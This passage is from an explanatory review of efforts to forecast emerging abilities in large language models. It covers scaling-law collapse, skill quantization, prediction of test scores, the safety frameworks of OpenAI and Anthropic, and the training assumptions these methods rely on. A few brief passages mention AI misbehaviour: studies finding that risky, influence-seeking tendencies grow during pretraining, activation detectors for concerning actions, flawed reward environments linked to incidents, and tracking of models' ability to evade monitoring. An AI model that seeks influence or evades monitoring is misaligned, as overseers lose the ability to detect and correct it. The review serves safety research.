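Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on chess games and small computer-generated images. The rescaled curves collapsed onto one another, as measurements from magnets of different sizes do near a critical temperature. The formula above assumes a constant learning rate. When the learning rate fell to zero during training, the common curve had a different shape, but the collapse became tighter. For up to the last half of the run, the rescaled curves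 of different-sized models differed by less than a single model's loss normally varies between random seeds. Dividing each curve by its own final value makes this possible because it removes much of the random variation specific to that run.

The collapse is also sensitive to mistakes. In the chess models, the optimal amount of data grew as p^1.02. When Qiu and colleagues used p^1.2 instead, the final losses were only slightly worse, but the loss curves clearly separated.

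Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, used this to monitor a family of language models called Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves collapsed only when three things matched across model sizes: the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and the fraction of the run over which the optimizer effectively averages its updates, which is 1/(ηγT) for a run of T steps. These quantities differ across Meta's Llama 2 models, and the curves do not collapse.

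One Celerity model had 1.8 billion parameters and was due to train on about 420 billion tokens, or 234 per parameter. Even after smoothing, its training loss visibly rose only after 90% of the run. Comparison with the rescaled loss curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had begun near 60%, about 126 billion tokens earlier, when the engineers restarted the job on a different set of machines. Through further tests, they traced it to a numerical error in the code that computes the loss, which occurred only at certain batch sizes. After they fixed the code and resumed from before the fault, the loss followed the smaller model's rescaled curve.

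Engineers can make this comparison during a run, before the final loss is known. Bergsma and colleagues estimate the final loss by lining up the new curve with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. The same idea lets them abandon poor settings early. In tests, they could pick a nearly optimal weight decay after 30% of training for models with 1.7 billion parameters and after 10% for models with 3.3 billion.

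A departure from the curve does not always mean a fault. The larger Celerity models also drifted from it late in training because their loss on the training data improved more than expected, while their loss on new data stayed on course. One fault in one family of models is not enough to estimate a false alarm rate. Still, this physics-style prediction helped find a fault in a real training run, which no measure of an approaching ability has yet done.

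### How many jumps make a smooth curve

A new ability would be much harder to see in the loss than the numerical fault. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) show why in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns them in order of how often they are useful. The frequency with which the kth skill is needed in text falls as a power of k.

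Suppose skill k is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and the loss from lacking it is proportional to that frequency. After the model has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss is proportional to the sum of 1/k² over the later skills, which is close to 1/n.

| Skills learned | Remaining loss | Share of the loss removed by the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.0952 | 9.5% |
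| 100 | 0.00995 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0009995 | 0.1% |

Although the model learns each skill in a single jump, the total loss follows a smooth power law. From the tenth skill onward, learning ten times as many skills cuts the loss roughly tenfold. If the model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn each skill, the data required for skill n grows as n², so the loss falls as one over the square root of the amount of data.

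It also shows that a good loss forecast gives little information about any one skill. If skill 1,000 arrived much later than expected, the loss would be off by only about 0.1% in the meantime, so a forecast accurate to 1% could not be used to tell whether a model has this skill. Induction heads leave a visible bump in the loss, but they are an unusually common skill because they help with repeated text of every kind. A dangerous skill that few documents require would be far down the list.

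Even if the quantization model is correct, a forecaster cannot predict when a network will learn a skill without knowing how often the training data requires it. An error of a factor of two in that frequency would change the predicted training time by a factor of two.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that behaves this way. It combined 500 parity problems, and a code in each input indicated which one to solve. The networks learned individual problems abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law. On real text, the Pythia models' loss dropped at one particular model size for some tokens, but for most tokens it improved at several sizes, as if many skills contributed to each prediction. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later work that divided a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs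 that were not visible in the average.

The power law is weak evidence for the model because the fixed-feature networks described above also produce one, although they learn each pattern gradually. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also considers skills learned one after another, and finds that the same frequencies then give a different exponent. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with skills being learned gradually, or abruptly in different orders.

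### Forecasting test scores

A model's overall loss does not determine its individual skills, so researchers have tried to predict scores on particular tests. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) first predict a model's loss on the task from its size and amount of training data, then convert that loss into accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly. In experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law in training computation when the number of tokens per parameter was fixed.

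No single formula predicts scores well on every test. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some scores level off as models grow and others get worse. It trains a neural network on the histories of public models to forecast scores. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

These methods work poorly when all the small models score close to zero, because there is no trend to extrapolate, and this is the case that matters most for a sudden ability. One solution is to fine-tune the small models on the task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) shows that this lowers the threshold at which models begin to succeed, and that more fine-tuning data lowers it further. A researcher can track how the threshold shifts with the amount of data and estimate where it would lie without fine-tuning, along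 with a range of uncertainty.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, use hints instead. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. The amount of help H then acts as a second control parameter alongside C, the logarithm of the training computation:

accuracy = S(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

S is an S-shaped curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling. Because C and H are added together, a given amount of help has the same effect as a certain amount of extra computation. The researchers fit the constants to small models that were given hints, then set H to zero and C to a large model's value.

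One method of predicting a large model's test score gives smaller models part of the solution as a hint. It was tested on Delphi, a series of models that differ mainly in scale, using the school mathematics test GSM8K. Without hints, accuracy stayed near its lowest level until about 10²² training operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. The best version of the method used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and came within 3 percentage points of the score of a model trained with 10²³, which was 25.9%. A standard scaling law gave a prediction 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it also used models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across several model families and harder tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

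This is the strongest published result on forecasting an ability that small models lack, and it covers a thousandfold increase in computation. But the large models already existed, and van Adrichem and colleagues chose the form of the curve after seeing how whole families of models behaved, so it was not a forecast made in advance. Their main comparison also leaves out tests on which every model in a family scored zero, because those are trivial to predict, but those tests would show a safety team the method's false alarms. The method also needs worked solutions or a stronger model, so it works only for abilities that someone has already thought to test.

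A forecast from pretraining can also go out of date as later training methods improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used earlier models to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining computation, then checked the estimate against later releases. The estimate remained fairly accurate on four of six tests, but the best attainable score in mathematical reasoning kept rising.

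Few of these studies measure harmful tendencies. One that does, *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), followed 255 models and found that risky behaviors related to capability and influence increased during pretraining, while adversarial ones did not. These trends describe groups of behaviors and do not predict when any one behavior will appear.

### What safety frameworks rely on

OpenAI's original safety framework aimed to "track, evaluate, forecast, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, describes tests during development and before deployment that are designed to detect when a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it wants tests it can run more often, because models now sometimes improve without a major new training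 run. Tests scheduled only around large increases in training computation could miss such improvements.

Events in 2026 led OpenAI to add checks during training. In August it found preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the highest threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment, as well as automatic detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. The detectors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concerning action coming to light. They check much more often than any schedule of tests, but they detect harmful behavior that is already happening.

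The same announcement also reported that OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale to see how the models behaved. This is closer to prediction because, like hyperparameter transfer, it assumes that small runs are informative about the large one, but the announcement gives no fitted curve, predicted date or margin of error. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It acknowledged that the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigor of such documents in aviation.

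In late 2025, Anthropic scheduled its full tests by growth in effective compute or time spent on fine-tuning. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 requires published Risk Reports on its models, and states that Anthropic cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. One threshold involves an extrapolated trend. Anthropic will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and if automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain, the threshold would be a gain of about 81-fold in a year, equal to two normal years' progress.

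That comparison uses a forecast of the overall pace of progress as a baseline and does not require predicting when a particular model will gain a particular ability. For that, both companies rely mainly on testing existing models.

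## Assumptions that frontier training breaks

Every method for forecasting an ability relies on simplifying assumptions about training, and frontier developers break several of them. A prediction can still hold when an assumption fails. For example, learning rates carry over from narrow networks to wide ones, even though Kosson and colleagues found that the theoretical reasoning for this stops holding early in training. For each assumption, it therefore matters how large an error it causes and whether theorists can correct it.

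| Assumption | Methods that need it | What frontier developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Layers are infinitely wide | Mean-field theory, including the lazy limit | Train deep networks of finite width on trillions of tokens |
| Examples are independent and simple in structure | Student-teacher models and the free-energy formula | Train on natural text and code, often in changing proportions |
| Training reaches thermal equilibrium | Comparisons of free energy and the Arrhenius law | Use random batches, whose noise differs by direction |
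| Each step follows the plain gradient | Exact solutions for linear networks and the 2/η limit on sharpness | Use optimizers such as Adam and vary the learning rate |
| The loss stays the same | Loss-landscape theory and scaling laws | Pretrain, fine-tune and then apply reinforcement learning |
| Researchers can average over many runs | Infinite-size theories and the calibration of alarms | Train the largest model once |

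### Finite width

The amount of training data and the number of outputs are probably bigger problems for mean-field theory in a large language model than depth is, because Caesar's correction is tiny when a network is much wider than it is deep. Developers train models that are thousands of neurons wide on trillions of tokens, far more data than the usual limit allows for. The predictions of Lauditi and colleagues failed most clearly for language models, which have far more outputs than neurons per layer.

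For networks with one hidden layer of N neurons, Huang and Deng report that the average discrepancy per neuron from the best infinite-width solution is at most the sum of two terms, one that decays exponentially during training and one proportional to 1/N. However, the proof requires the researcher to add uniform random noise, so it does not cover deep networks trained with ordinary batch noise.

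A researcher can also estimate the error by repeating an experiment at several widths. Suppose a transition occurs at step 5,200 at width 1,000 and at step 5,100 at width 2,000. If the error is inversely proportional to width, the transition should occur at step 5,050 at width 4,000 and approach step 5,000 as the width grows. A run at width 4,000 would test this prediction, provided the researcher averages over enough seeds to measure a difference of 50 steps.

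### Natural text and changing mixtures

The free-energy formula measures data in independent examples, but neighboring tokens in a text depend on one another. In the earlier example, a Bayesian learner switched to the more complex solution after about 54,500 independent examples. If ten tokens carried as much information as one independent example, the switch would come after about 545,000 tokens. The formula does not give this conversion rate, which probably differs between poetry and computer code.

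Theorists also have no simple description of text to put into their equations, which is a more basic difficulty. Simon and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about theory, concede that data distributions "have defied simple characterization".

Most solvable models assume a fixed data distribution, which adds further error when the data changes during a run. Dong's small Pythia model failed to learn induction when the repeated passages arrived too late, so the outcome depends on the timing of the data as well as its average composition.

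For now, the best remedy is to train small models on the planned data mixture, in the planned order. Wang and Murfet's reweighting experiments suggest that theory can already predict which way some changes to the data will push a network, but not when the resulting transition will happen.

### Noise that never settles into equilibrium

Free-energy comparisons and the Arrhenius law both start from the equilibrium formula, in which the probability of a set of parameters is proportional to e^(−L/T). Huang and Deng explain that training would approach this distribution if batch noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point on the landscape. In practice, the noise tends to be strongest where the loss curves most sharply.

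If the loss has curvature a in some direction and noise adds variance s per unit of time, the parameter settles into fluctuations with variance s/(2a). These raise the average loss by ½a × s/(2a) = s/4. With uniform noise, s/4 is the same in every direction, so one effective temperature describes them all. If s is instead proportional to the curvature, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 100 times the extra loss, and therefore 100 times the effective temperature.

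Uneven noise can also keep the parameters circulating. Suppose two parameters have the loss ½(ax² + by²), and the noise in each has variance s per unit of time, with a correlation of ρ between them. The average of x·dy/dt − y·dx/dt, which is positive for counterclockwise motion, is then

sρ(a − b)/(a + b)

In equilibrium this average is zero, because every movement is as common as its reverse. Here it is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated or the two curvatures are equal. Otherwise the parameters keep circulating even after their distribution has stopped changing, which physicists call a non-equilibrium steady state. The time a network spends in a region then depends on the noise there as well as the loss, so the phase with the lowest free energy may not be the most probable one.

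Researchers also disagree about how often batch noise produces very large jumps. Huang and Deng describe a theory in which such jumps are common, so the time to escape a valley depends mainly on its width and hardly on its depth. The Arrhenius law, which is based on depth, would then rely on the wrong property of the landscape. Another explanation for large gradients in language models is that a few words are very common and most are rare. If so, changing the text would also change the noise.

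It is hard to say how much error the equilibrium assumption causes in practice. Ersoy and Wiesner calculated a barrier that was far too low, but they attribute this to the number of directions in which the parameters can move, not to the uneven noise.

Theorists have found the exact long-run distribution under realistic batch noise for diagonal linear networks, a very simple type in which each input has its own product of weights. These networks have phase transitions. For larger networks, researchers can measure the noise at a checkpoint, but they cannot yet use the measurement to predict when a transition will happen. Estimates of the local learning coefficient do not solve this problem, because the sampler adds its own uniform noise.

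### Optimizers and learning-rate schedules

Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a weight with consistently tiny gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients. This removes the cause of the plateau in the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, where small weights grow slowly because their gradients are small.

In an idealized version of Adam, every weight moves by η per step in the direction that lowers the loss. A pattern carried by two equal weights w has strength w², and w grows at a constant rate. Starting from a strength of 0.001, the network takes about 0.68/η steps to learn half of a pattern of strength 1, and about 0.47/η steps to learn half of a pattern of strength 0.5. The weaker pattern therefore gets halfway first, whereas under gradient descent it took 1.8 times as long as the stronger one. Reducing the starting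 strength from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubled the delay under gradient descent, but here it adds less than 5% to the time for the stronger pattern.

This exaggerates the difference, because real Adam averages over several steps and acts on individual weights, while a pattern usually involves many weights at once. Still, a theorist cannot assume that a network trained with Adam will learn its skills in the same order as a model trained by gradient descent.

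Learning rate schedules also matter, since the lead time of Howe's alarm for induction heads depended on the learning rate. Huang and Deng compare lowering the learning rate to cooling a liquid into a glass, where the molecules are stuck in whatever arrangement they had. Similarly, a network that would have crossed a barrier at a high learning rate may stay where it is once the rate has fallen.

Theorists can correct for some of these differences. For example, gradient descent with a small but finite step closely follows a smooth path on the modified loss

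L + (η/4)|∇L|²

Along a direction where the learning rate times the curvature is 0.2, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 0.8. A smooth path gives 0.819 on the original loss and 0.803 on the modified loss. At the edge of stability, where the product is 2, the correction fails. The actual step moves the parameter to the opposite side of the bottom at the same distance, while the modified loss predicts that the distance shrinks to 2% of its previous value. Cohen and Damian's averaged equations work better there, but they need a separate derivation for each optimizer.

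### Pretraining loss after reinforcement learning

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argues for using pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026). He claims that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. He reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is another name for the same quantity.

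Reinforcement learning can change a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan replied in December with scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability, which were reported in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

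The same pattern appears over longer periods. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

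These indexes are better for ranking models than for measuring distances between them. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. Ranking GPT-4.5 below o3 is enough to show the problem with pretraining loss, but a claim that progress has doubled in speed depends more on the scale.

Loss-landscape theory can still apply when the training objective changes if researchers replace the loss with one that suits the new stage, as Elliott and colleagues did with regret. Their agent had one task and a fixed reward, whereas Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each a task with its own scoring. 凤凰网 reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Whenever engineers add or repair an environment, they change the landscape the model is training on. Kaplan recommends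 tracking the model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, alongside pretraining loss.

### One run, and the defense of crude models

Developers can repeat a small run with many seeds, but they do a frontier run only once. This matters more for predicting individual skills than for predicting how many skills a model will learn. Suppose a model has an independent 50% chance of learning each of 1,000 skills. The total will typically be within about 16 of 500, or 3%, but developers can't predict better than chance whether the model will learn any particular skill.

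A crude model can be good enough to predict coarse quantities, such as the loss, even if several of its assumptions are false. This is close to the best defense of physics-style theory. Simon and colleagues call their program "learning mechanics" and compare it to the physics of gases and fluids, which describes pressure and flow without following individual molecules. They aim for accurate average-case predictions of coarse quantities and do not expect a theory to describe everything about a network. Bergsma and colleagues, for example, used loss curves to find a numerical fault without any account of what the model was learning.

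Simon and colleagues also want a theory with explicit limits. They expect it to fail in some small or specially constructed cases and accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic training. They admit that theory still plays little role in everyday practice.

The defense is convincing for total loss, but it is weaker for safety, where a single skill may matter more than the average. It also requires the parts of the network to be nearly independent. If every pair of the 1,000 skills had a correlation of 0.1, the typical variation in the total would rise from 16 to about 159. Skills that share a component, such as an induction head, could easily be this correlated.

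Simon and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, will supply the missing detail, much as biology supplies detail that physics leaves out. Howe's successful alarm fits this view because it relied on knowing how induction heads are built.

### Calibration that expires

A method that works on many runs of one training recipe may still fail on the next recipe. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this progress as reducing the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform*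 (2026), Anthropic staff clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A forecast that uses computation as its only control parameter would miss most of what changed between models.

An old trend can quickly become useless, as OpenAI's data show. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. At the new rate, a year of improvement under the old trend takes about seven weeks. The set of code is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the change in slope is partly a measurement artifact.

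Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counted 36 innovations in the pretraining of two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Any of them could shift a previously measured constant, such as the ratio of about 1.2 between the formation of a previous-token head and the arrival of induction.

Researchers can measure these constants again in small runs of the new recipe, but the benefit of some innovations can be tiny or even negative at that scale and grow with computation, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites an experiment that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 28 times at 10^17, and the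 researchers extrapolated this to 91 times at the scale of the first transformers. A test only at 10^15 operations would have underestimated that extrapolated figure roughly fifteenfold.

A forecaster should therefore recalibrate at several scales and check whether the constants drift. If they do, the forecast for a frontier run needs a wider range than the small runs alone would justify.

### Abilities that nobody has named

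Physicists normally find a transition by measuring its order parameter, but the order parameter is unknown for an ability that nobody has foreseen. Barez and colleagues trace this problem to the fact that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

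Even the predicted window is meaningful only for a particular tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 180. A loss of 0.70 per token in the first model corresponds to 0.51 in the second. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for comparing companies. They are more worried that a company could change its tokenizer or training objective in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model less capable.

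Physicists can sometimes locate a transition without knowing its order parameter. For example, a material's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one degree, often peaks or jumps at a transition, whatever is changing inside it. The local learning coefficient and the distance between a model's outputs at successive checkpoints are attempts to do the same for neural networks. Both can show that a model is reorganizing, but a narrow skill may barely affect the learning coefficient, and the output distance can detect a new skill only if some of the test prompts require it.

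A general signal could still help engineers decide when to look more closely. If it changed without explanation, they could save extra checkpoints and run a wider set of tests. They would then need to find the new ability by experiment, and a steady signal would not be good evidence that no new ability had formed.

### Capability that no training curve records

A model can also become more capable after training, without any change to its weights, if the user runs it with more computation. Suppose it solves a problem in 1% of attempts and a program can check the answers. It then finds at least one correct answer 63% of the time with 100 independent attempts, and 99% of the time with 500.

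Tools can have an even sharper effect on long tasks. If a task has 500 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task without a mistake in about 0.7% of attempts. If a tool detects every error and lets the model retry the failed step once, with the same 99% reliability, the chance of failing a step drops to 0.01% and the model completes the task 95% of the time. Both calculations assume independent errors and the second assumes perfect error detection, which rarely hold in real tasks, but they show how an ability can appear suddenly without a transition in the network.

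This also complicates comparing GPT-4o with the later reasoning models. Models such as o1 and o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of their advantage comes from computation at the time of use, but we can't determine how much from the two scores.

Researchers can treat this computation as another control parameter. Van Adrichem and colleagues did something similar when they measured how accuracy depends on both training computation and hints. An evaluator could test each checkpoint with several computation budgets and sets of tools, then extrapolate to larger budgets. However, the extrapolation would cover only existing tools. Outside developers can build new ones after the model's release, when it is too late for the company to stop training.
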